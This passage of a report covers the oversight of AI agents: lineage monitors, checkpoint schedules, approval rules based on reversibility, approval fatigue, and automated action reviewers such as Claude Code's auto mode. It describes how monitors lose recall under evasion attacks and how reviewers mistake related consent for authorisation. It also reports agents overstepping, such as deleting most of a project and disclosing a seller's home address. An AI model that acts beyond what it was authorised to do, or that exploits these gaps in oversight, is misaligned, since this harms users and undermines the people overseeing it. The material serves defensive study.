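The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this separately, using two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, as the assistants. They compared a setting in which the software approved every action with one in which it blocked any action with a verdict of "violation" or "unknown".

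| Assistant | Blocking | Unsafe effects in 120 malicious runs | Harmless tasks completed, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 | 104 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 | 110 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 | 106 |

Blocking prevented nearly nine in ten unsafe effects, but each assistant completed four fewer harmless tasks. That reduction in unsafe effects is much larger than the effect any screen had on human reviewers, though the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Each check added a median of 24 milliseconds and needed no further calls to a language model.

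Hossain and colleagues removed parts of the monitor one at a time and measured its recall, the share of violations it detected. The full monitor detected 86.2% of cumulative violations. It detected 60.0% without the links between files and 20.0% without its running record of earlier steps. When it no longer compared actions with the user's own restriction, recall fell to 37.5% and false alarms rose from 4.2% to 12.5%. General warnings about sensitive data therefore cannot replace a specific rule such as "summary totals only".

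When part of the record was missing, recall for cumulative violations fell to 63.8%. But the number of unsafe effects rose only from 6 to 8 in 120 runs, presumably because many of the undetected violations were classified as "unknown" and the software blocked those too. Harmless tasks were affected more, with their completion rate falling to 76.7%. An incomplete record may therefore be fairly safe if the software blocks whatever it can't judge, but users would be tempted to turn such a system off.

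False alarms also look rare partly because half of the test cases were violations. The monitor flagged 107 of 120 violating actions and 5 of 120 harmless ones, so about 96% of its alarms were right. If only one action in a hundred were a violation, the same error rates would give about 0.9 correct alarms and 4.1 false ones per hundred actions, so more than four in five alarms would be wrong.

It is hard to say how these results would carry over to current products. Stronger models resist hidden instructions better, so they would probably propose fewer unsafe actions. But they also write more of their own scripts and use more varied tools, which makes lineage harder to follow. The test used only 24 attack templates. When Hossain and colleagues tried attacks designed to evade the monitor, its recall for cumulative violations dropped to 75.0%.

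### A record that spans several companies

The monitor works only if its record of what happened is reliable. In the experiments, every tool ran in a sandbox that the researchers controlled. A real version of the invoice job might read from an accounting service, save the file to another company's drive and send it through a third company's email.

The assistant's own software is the natural place to keep the record, since all three tool calls pass through it. Without help from the other companies, it could log that the rows came from the accounting service and went into report.csv. But it would miss changes made inside a service, such as a colleague pasting invoice rows into the shared file before the assistant sends it. If the assistant works through a signed-in browser instead of a connector, its software may record only clicks and typing, which are much weaker evidence of where data came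 from. Files that existed before the record began have no recorded history, so someone has to decide which of them are sensitive.

One long-standing idea is to attach the rules to the data. Lahjouji and Colaco describe "sticky policies", limits on use that travel with data from one organisation to another. The drive could then refuse to share report.csv with the auditor even if the assistant's software had lost track of it. This requires each company to preserve and enforce the policy, and a copy made by a service that ignores it would lose that protection.

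The closest deployed equivalent is in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Companies can give their files sensitivity labels, and when Copilot creates a document from labelled sources, the document takes the highest-priority label among them. In an example from Microsoft, a proposal based on a "Highly Confidential" analysis and a "Confidential" brief becomes "Highly Confidential". If Copilot can't apply the inherited label to an existing document, it doesn't add the text. Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026) reports that, according to Microsoft's release notes of 1 July, files that Copilot generates inherit labels in this way, and users are notified if labelling fails.

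This is a simpler form of lineage in which the document keeps one label and no list of its sources. If the invoice rows are "Confidential", a file of totals and a file of copied rows both become "Confidential". The auditor can then open both files or neither, so the label can't limit the auditor to the totals.

Inheritance is also largely limited to Microsoft's own services. According to Microsoft, Copilot cannot use other organisations' labels, and its chat does not recognise labels on external data brought in through plugins and connectors. Most of that data is unlikely to have labels. Even within Microsoft's suite, Copilot does not recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats.

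A common standard for labels might eventually help, but in March 2026 a joint GitHub and OpenAI proposal for trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) wrote that month that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session, so a label on one tool cannot settle whether it is safe. They also warned that a connector's description of itself can be false, and that labels inform a decision but do not enforce it. Even an accurate label on a mail tool would not show what is in report.csv.

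Other products check actions without this kind of record. UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* describes a check of proposed tool calls against the user's intent and rules in plain language. This could catch a message to the wrong person, but the announcement doesn't mention any record of what an attachment was made from. None of these products, including the five that Michael and Roesner tested, gives users a record of data moving between different companies' services.

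In a research prototype, Palumbo and colleagues connected FORGE to OpenClaw to stop private information from passing between agents through their shared memory. A user who runs the assistant locally can in principle record everything it does on their own machine, but can't see what an outside service does with a file.

A lineage record that spanned services would also help a user who withdraws consent partway through a job. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that another agent may then carry on as if the consent still held. The record could show the user which agents and services had already received the invoice rows.

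## When an assistant should stop and ask

An assistant could show an approval screen after every step, only at the end, or at chosen checkpoints, where the user confirms the work so far. Confirming every step catches a mistake before it spreads but takes up most of the time the user hoped to save. If the user reviews the work only once, at the end, they may find that the assistant went wrong near the start and has to repeat nearly everything.

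### How small error rates add up

If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. An assistant that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 36%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to time: an agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

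Real agents can complete long chains of subtasks more often than their success rate on single subtasks would predict. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on simulated jobs made of up to 20 linked subtasks, in which the agent sends requests to web services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did them separately, which predicts a success rate of about 35% for a chain of 20. It passed 72.7% of those chains.

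Part of the gap comes from how Wan and colleagues graded each chain. They graded only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones needed, so some mistakes didn't count. The other likely reason is that a model which copes with the start of a job tends to cope with the rest.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline rather than an established law. It suggests that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that nobody can yet predict which. If so, an early checkpoint is more useful than calculations based on independent errors imply, because it can show the user which way the run is going.

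### A model of the user's time

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use three agents that operate a screen, on tasks such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked confirming only at the end, but a participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

When a result looked wrong, the participants mostly followed the same pattern. They confirmed that there was a problem, diagnosed it by going through the steps from the beginning, corrected the agent, and waited while it redid the work from the faulty step onwards. Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for the expected time a task still needs. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*:

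*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c*(*j*) + *P*(*i*, *j*) · *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*i*, *m*) · [*D*(*i*, *m*) + *f*(*m*) + *R*(*m*, *j*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, since any of them could be the first mistake. The symbols mean:

- *T*(*i*, *j*) is the expected time still needed to get the whole task right.
- *c*(*j*) is the time the user takes to confirm the work at step *j*.
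- *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that every step from *i* + 1 to *j* is correct, found by multiplying their success rates.
- *F*(*i*, *m*) is the probability that step *m* is the first mistake, which means that the steps before it succeed and *m* fails.
- *D*(*i*, *m*) is the time the user takes to diagnose the problem by inspecting steps *i* + 1 to *m* one at a time.
- *f*(*m*) is the time the user takes to tell the agent how to fix step *m*.
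- *R*(*m*, *j*) is the time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j*.
- *V*(*x*) is the lowest expected time from verified step *x* onwards, using the best choice of next checkpoint. After the last step it is zero.

The confirmation always takes the user's time. If the work is correct, the task continues from *j*. If it isn't, diagnosing the error, correcting it and redoing the work take more time, and the task continues from the last good step. The formula leaves out the first run of each step, which takes the same time under any schedule.

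The best choice at one step depends on the value of later choices, so the calculation starts at the end of the task and works backwards. When it reaches the start, it has already determined the best continuation from every later point.

The model assumes that the user recognises a mistake at a checkpoint and can find where it began. This is optimistic, because participants missed an error in 5 of the 40 trials in the first study. Some had expected the agent to correct it later.

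### The calculation for five steps

Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose success rates are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing a step each take one unit of time. They ignore the correction time *f*, because every mistake needs correcting whatever the schedule. The whole run is correct about 32% of the time.

Once the user has verified step 4, only the final check remains. Call the expected time from there *x*. The check costs 1. There is a 15% chance that step 5 is wrong, in which case diagnosing and redoing it cost 2 and the user is back in the same position:

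*x* = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + *x*), so *x* = 1.3 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.53

With that value known, the formula gives the two options after step 3, then the three after step 2, and so on. The lowest value in each row is in bold:

| Last verified step | Next check after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | | | | | **1.53** |
| 3 | | | | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| 2 | | | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
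| 1 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| None | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |

The best time for the first check is after step 2, and the next is after step 5. The checks are unevenly spaced because the two weakest steps come first, and the user should review them before the agent builds on them. The schedule changes if something goes wrong. For example, if the user finds at the first check that step 1 was right but step 2 was wrong, the next check moves to step 3.

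In this example, the schedule takes 7.51 units on average, compared with 8.96 for confirming every step and 9.68 for confirming only at the end, as agents usually do.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. The study did not involve anyone's own accounts. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single confirmation at the end.

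Checkpoints reduced the average completion time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%). Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred them and seven preferred confirming at the end. The saving depended on when the agent erred. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late errors.

Every task in this comparison contained a mistake, so the results overstate the average time that checkpoints would save in use. Checkpoints only add time to a run without mistakes, and at the success rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have had none. Participants' preference for checkpoints is perhaps the more robust result. They spent only 9% of their time on diagnosis, but several said that searching a long history for an unknown error was confusing.

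### What changes when agents are more reliable

Zhou and colleagues justified frequent checks by citing success rates of 30% to 60% on benchmarks such as OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer. Those figures are now out of date. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of OSWorld's tasks, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model places a check after nearly every step when each step succeeds 70% of the time or less. When each succeeds 99% of the time, it places a check only at the end. The model's structure is the same in both cases.

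A rough calculation shows how fast the checks thin out. Suppose each step fails with a small probability *q*, and the user checks every *L* steps. The confirmations cost *c* ÷ *L* per step. A mistake costs the user about half an interval of diagnosis and the agent about half an interval of redoing, which adds *q* × (*d* + *r*) × *L* ÷ 2 per step, where *d* and *r* are the times to diagnose and redo one step. The total is lowest when:

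*L* ≈ √(2*c* ÷ (*q*(*d* + *r*)))

If confirming takes 10 seconds, diagnosing 3 and redoing 10, as in the simulation, this gives a check about every 4 steps at 91% reliability, every 12 at 99% and every 39 at 99.9%. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes needs about a third as many checks.

People also give better agents longer jobs, which makes checkpoints necessary again. OSWorld 2.0 tasks take GPT-6 Astra roughly 40 minutes each, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the model scores 72.6% on them with partial credit. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit but 41.7% under strict grading, from a run in which Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would have about a 42% chance of completing 87 steps without a mistake.

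Two systems with nearly the same average accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Actions that nobody can redo

The formula assumes the agent can fix any mistake by spending a few more seconds redoing the action correctly. This is true of a wrong item in a shopping cart, but not of a bank transfer or a message sent to the wrong person, who still has it after the agent sends it to the right one. Nor is it true of Matt Robb's home address, which Muse had already given to a buyer.

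The assistant also has to ask just before such a step, because a checkpoint after a payment is too late. In the birthday errand, it has to ask before placing the order, while the user can still correct the date or the edition. The formula is still useful for the reversible steps in between.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) provide a way to identify those actions. They argue that exact restoration is possible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the user or agent can put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. Muse's disclosure fails the last condition, so deleting the message would not have restored Robb's privacy.

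Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each. The examples here apply their definitions to the kinds of task this report has used:

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up a date in the calendar | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Ordering a book that the shop will take back for a known fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
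| Hard to recover | Changing who can open a shared folder | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Emailing the accounts to an outsider | Never act without authorisation |

The same tool can fall into different classes. Changing a private file is restorable only if the software has saved a copy first. Even then, rolling the whole file back can erase edits that somebody else made after the agent, as it did in all eight of Waghmare and Sufi's test cases.

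Compensating for an action is weaker than undoing it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. This may solve the practical problem, but the recipient has still read both messages. Few assistants can do even this systematically. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that very few systems can reverse an effect such as a payment or deletion.

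### A rule from likelihood, severity and reversibility

Developers already use reversibility to decide when agents should ask for approval. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lets a coding agent edit local files freely but requires it to ask before it deletes files, sends messages or changes shared systems. Approval in one context does not cover others. The safety prompt for browser agents in *Morae* (2025) requires confirmation before a purchase but not before adding an item to a cart. *Magentic-UI* (2025) also calls for approval before its browser agent types sensitive information, which makes sense because a website may receive text before anyone presses "submit".

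A simple rule combines reversibility with the other two considerations. Let *q* be the chance that the action is wrong, *S* the loss if it is wrong and stays wrong, and *r* the share of that loss the user can recover. The expected lasting loss is then:

*q* × *S* × (1 − *r*)

The assistant should ask when this loss, multiplied by the chance that the user would notice the mistake, exceeds the cost of interrupting. Suppose an interruption costs 25 cents of the user's time and the user would notice half of all mistakes (a later section gives measured rates). The assistant should then ask whenever the expected lasting loss is above 50 cents. The figures below are invented to show how the rule works:

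| Action | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Recoverable | Expected lasting loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sister's email | 5% | $1 | 0% | $0.05 | Go ahead |
| Draft an email to the auditor | 10% | $200 | 99% | $0.20 | Go ahead |
| Send the auditor the accounts | 2% | $2,000 | 0% | $40 | Ask |
| Move old invoices to a trash folder | 5% | $500 | 99% | $0.25 | Go ahead and tell the user |
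| Delete them permanently | 5% | $500 | 0% | $25 | Ask |
| Buy a $30 book that costs $5 to return | 5% | $30 | 83% | $0.25 | Go ahead, if within an agreed budget |
| Transfer $900 to a new payee | 2% | $900 | 0% | $18 | Ask |

The two deletions differ only in reversibility, and the two payments differ mainly in size and reversibility. So "deleting" and "paying" are too broad as permission categories, at least if the assistant is meant to ask only when it matters.

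Reading data can raise *q* for a later message if the data contains hidden instructions, and can raise the message's *S* if the data is private, even though reading looks harmless in the table. To account for this, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any call that could send data out as irreversible once a session has read data, unless the user has approved the destination in advance.

One study replayed 2,158 recorded runs of simulated tasks, all by the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to test software that pauses an assistant before certain actions. The software would have paused before the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where that action could be identified. A rule based only on whether a call reads or writes would have paused before 18. The software would have caught the other 11 because it treats web pages as a possible way for data to leave, since even a request to open a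 page can carry information out.

The least reliable number in the rule is *q*, especially if the assistant has to estimate it. *SEAM* (2026) paused screen-operating agents just before they confirmed an action and asked them whether to submit or stop. This question reduced harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 percentage points when the fact that made the action harmful was on the page in front of them. It made almost no difference when they had read the fact several steps earlier, in the email with the request. An assistant that works across several systems will often have read the deciding fact earlier, in another application.

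An attacker also makes *q* misleading, because the attacker chooses the case in which the assistant will fail. For both reasons, the assistant should ask before any severe and irreversible action, even when its estimate of *q* is low, and use the calculation to decide whether to ask before other actions.

Asking a question causes less delay if the assistant can keep working while it waits for the answer, though the user still has to read the question. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question in Codex and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes assumptions where that seems sensible but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions.

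Blind users have more reason than sighted users to want an assistant to stop and ask, because they cannot glance at the screen and so have fewer chances to notice a mistake while it is happening. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of blind users and agents that operate desktop applications, participants wanted agents to confirm their assumptions before taking actions that are hard to undo.

### Why asking more often can be less safe

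*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests make users scrutinize each one less, until they review them by reflex. This could happen if a cautious developer has the assistant ask about nearly everything.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated how this could affect safety. The test set was 125 possible actions by a coding agent, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, chosen to be hard to judge. An AI model gave most of them a risk score, and the software sent every action above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until the number of requests reached a set capacity. Each further request lowered the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, for example, the catch rate was 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onward.

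A low threshold therefore sends the reviewer more dangerous actions but makes each review worse. For every capacity tested, the safest policy was to ask about some of the actions:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
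| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue. The result shows that asking less can be safer if people tire in roughly this way, but not whether they do. The formula also has no term for rest, so it fits a long session better than a few prompts spread over a day.

By Turan's own labels, 83 of the 125 actions (66%) needed approval or should never have run, so asking about 64% of them was hardly excessive. Far fewer actions are dangerous in a normal week of email and shopping, so the best rate for ordinary use would presumably be much lower.

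An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer. In the same simulation, with a capacity of 25, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the policy asked the reviewer about 88% of routine actions, the reviewer approved the malicious one 40% of the time. Under a policy that asked about 26%, the attack did not work until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

Rules based on reversibility can easily produce too many prompts. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, their software would have prompted the user 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt. A list of approved recipients or a spending limit would remove some of these prompts while keeping those for unusual actions.

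Any such policy also needs someone to decide which actions are risky, and Turan found only moderate agreement on that. An AI model playing three reviewer personas labelled the 125 actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden. The personas' Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Because the reviewers were simulated, this figure is only a proxy for human disagreement. The "pragmatic" persona called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called only 45.

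The classification of tools is also unsettled. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings for the five reversibility classes, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. Part of the disagreement was about whether to count everyone who might see a change.

Much of this disagreement is about how much risk a person will accept, though some may be about facts. A lawyer may mind a client seeing a rough draft much more than a freelancer would. The severity *S* in the rule therefore has to come from the user, at least for common actions such as sending a message. ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" setting lets users choose how often the assistant asks, but it works only to the extent that they agree with OpenAI about which actions are low-risk.

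## Approval by the user and approval by an automated check

How often an assistant should ask for approval depends partly on whether users catch mistakes when it asks. Nearly all the measurements come from Claude Code and Codex, two coding assistants whose users mostly judge commands and file changes, not emails or purchases.

### How programmers answer approval prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do nearly anything on a computer.

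Users can approve most actions without being careless, because most of what a coding assistant proposes is harmless. Even the automated reviewer in Codex approves about 99% of the actions that reach it. Claude Code's users are also willing to refuse, and they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan sets out the intended work as a whole, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. But users may have rejected plans because they preferred another approach rather than because they spotted a danger, so the 39% is weak evidence of how well people review plans for safety.

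The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. In the study, new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

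Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run unless something goes wrong, and then they step in. That is plausible, though people who reach 750 sessions are presumably the ones the tool has worked well for. Not every interruption is supervision, either. About a third supplied missing context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

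Interrupting an agent also works better in programming than in errands such as sending email. A programmer who sees an agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. To stop an assistant from emailing the wrong person, the user would have to be watching at that moment and react within a second or so.

### User review in 290 incident reports

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness with no demonstrated effect. Most of the agents were coding assistants.

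User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt contained too little information for the user to make a sound decision. A few reports had both problems. For example, a prompt might name a setup script without showing what the script will do to the user's files.

In most of the 105 reports, then, there was no approval prompt for the user to misread. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the number of prompts, since a session can produce hundreds and people switch them off to get work done. One user disabled delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

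People post about failures, so a collection like this can't show how often an approval prompt prevented one, or the rate of harm per session. Zhong and colleagues counted three kinds of cause, and many reports had more than one. The software around the model was a cause in 218 reports, the model in 168, and user review in fewer than either.

### How an automated reviewer decides

Developers have responded by giving the decision to a second AI model. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in detail. A proposed action goes through up to four stages:

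1. Fixed rules allow the easy cases. Claude can read files, search, edit files inside the current project and do anything the user has specifically allowed, all without review.
2. Everything else goes to the reviewer, which gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the reviewer considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
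4. If it still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to the user.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations so that Claude can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also withholds the results of tool calls, because they can contain hidden instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns Claude about suspicious text.

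More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and interfering with other people's work. The reviewer must also decide whether the user authorised the action, a stricter test than whether the action is relevant. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this because the user never named that job and it might belong to someone else.

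Codex's reviewer checks requests to leave the sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can act freely. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, turning it on changes who reviews these requests but not the sandbox's limits. Meta's Sentinel checks traffic instead of commands. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review | Meta's Sentinel |
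|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Actions that fixed rules have not already allowed | Requests to act outside the sandbox | Everything Muse sends out of its virtual machine |
| What it goes by | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The user's intent, the environment, a security policy and the likely effect | Whether an existing policy authorises the action |
| When the user decides | After repeated blocks, or when Claude asks | When Codex finds no safer route and stops to ask | When no policy covers the action |

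### The trial with 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did coding work in a test environment and answered approval prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it.

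The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands. Auto mode alone stopped 937, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it allowed.

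Testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the best direct evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because even fresh testers missed five in six dangerous commands. Turan's simulated reviewer, which started out perfect and never fell below 20%, performed much better than these testers.

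Users' expectations may matter as much as their tiredness. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 45% of unsafe requests even with a conventional prompt, but their only task was to judge requests. A programmer who has approved 40 harmless commands has little reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

The previous section's rule for when to ask assumed that users notice half of all mistakes. If they notice 13.6%, a 25-cent interruption is worthwhile only when the expected lasting loss exceeds about $1.84, instead of 50 cents. At 5%, the threshold is $5. The expected losses from emailing the accounts, permanently deleting the invoices and paying a new payee were all far above that, so the assistant should still ask about them, but there is much less reason to ask about small things.

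There are good reasons to distrust the exact figures. Anthropic sells the product, arranged the test, and benefits if users accept fewer interruptions. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they lost nothing by approving the deletion of a database. People would probably check a command more carefully if it threatened a year of their own work. But they would have to do more than six times better to match auto mode, which seems unlikely for someone clicking through dozens of prompts a day, though quite possible for someone who sees one a week.

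### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use of Claude Code in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a company's live database, for example, counted as serious harm. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

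These users had their own work at stake, which answers the main objection to the trial. But flagged sessions are not a random sample, and the percentages depend on how many sessions of each kind the safety systems flagged. If they flagged one in 100 manual sessions and three in 100 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in about 0.06% of all manual sessions and 0.07% of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse. Those flagging rates are invented, but such a reversal can't be ruled out without the real ones.

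The two groups of users also differed, because people still had to choose auto mode. Those who chose it may have been more skilled or had safer projects. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August, so later data should include many more people who never made a choice and allow a fairer comparison.

### Where automated reviewers go wrong

Clearly dangerous commands are easier to catch than actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic tested auto mode's reviewer, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped in this way. The reviewer let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff.

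OpenAI's comparable figure comes from invented cases, in which Codex's reviewer stopped 90.3% of the agent's overreaching actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Adversarial testing has found weaknesses in the checks used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all three companies have worked to fix them.

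In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the recorded history of those changes. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

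This is a serious weakness for an assistant that handles people's correspondence. Matt Robb's permission to reply to buyers is the same sort of evidence as "clean up the PR", because in both cases the user really did consent, but to a related action. Auto mode's written rules are strict, and treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under those rules, a reviewer should have stopped Muse from giving out Robb's address, but it might not have, because this is the kind of judgement it most often gets wrong.

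The reviewer also isn't meant to catch every kind of mistake. In the birthday errand, suppose the assistant enters the dinner on the wrong Saturday. Creating a calendar event isn't dangerous, and a reviewer built like auto mode's wouldn't receive the sister's email, so it couldn't tell that the date was wrong. A user who knows the date could spot the error on the card at once. Replacing the user's approval with an automated check removes that chance, even if the check is better at recognising danger.

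### From code to email and shopping

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The browser extension already offers three modes. In Manual, Claude asks before each action. In Auto, the reviewer decides and Claude pauses to ask when needed. In Skip, Claude doesn't ask and nothing checks its actions. Anthropic makes Auto the default in the side panel for Cowork, its assistant for office work.

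Anthropic says it used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the data cover only Claude Code. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial for email, calendars or shopping. Hossain and colleagues tested people on such tasks, but their automatic block used lineage records rather than a second model's judgement. Evidence about office work may take a while to arrive, because software engineering accounts for nearly half of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public interface. The Decoder reports that no other field accounts for more than a few per cent.

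The finding about user approval probably also applies to assistants that act across connected apps. There is no obvious reason people would read requests to approve calendar changes more carefully than programmers read commands, and many programmers understand a command better than most people understand what a connected app can do.

The reviewer's 89% is harder to apply to email. The text of a command that erases a disk is enough to show that it is dangerous, but an email with last month's figures is routine if it goes to the bookkeeper and a serious leak if it goes to a supplier. The reviewer can't tell which it is without knowing who these people are and what the user has told them before. By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository the user is working in. It lets Claude edit project files freely because version control keeps earlier copies, which makes the edits easy to review.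 Email has no similar safeguard once a message has been sent.

In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Of the other 720, the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Trębacz and colleagues emphasise that sessions stop for approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval, but the sandbox had already let 93% of the actions run without any model's judgement. An assistant that sends messages, books tables and buys things acts outside any sandbox much of the time, so it would depend more heavily on the reviewer.

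### Who controls the reviewer

Users know when they have approved an action themselves, but an automated reviewer can approve one without the user noticing. Michael and Roesner suspected this had happened when Claude created email drafts despite the "Needs approval" setting.

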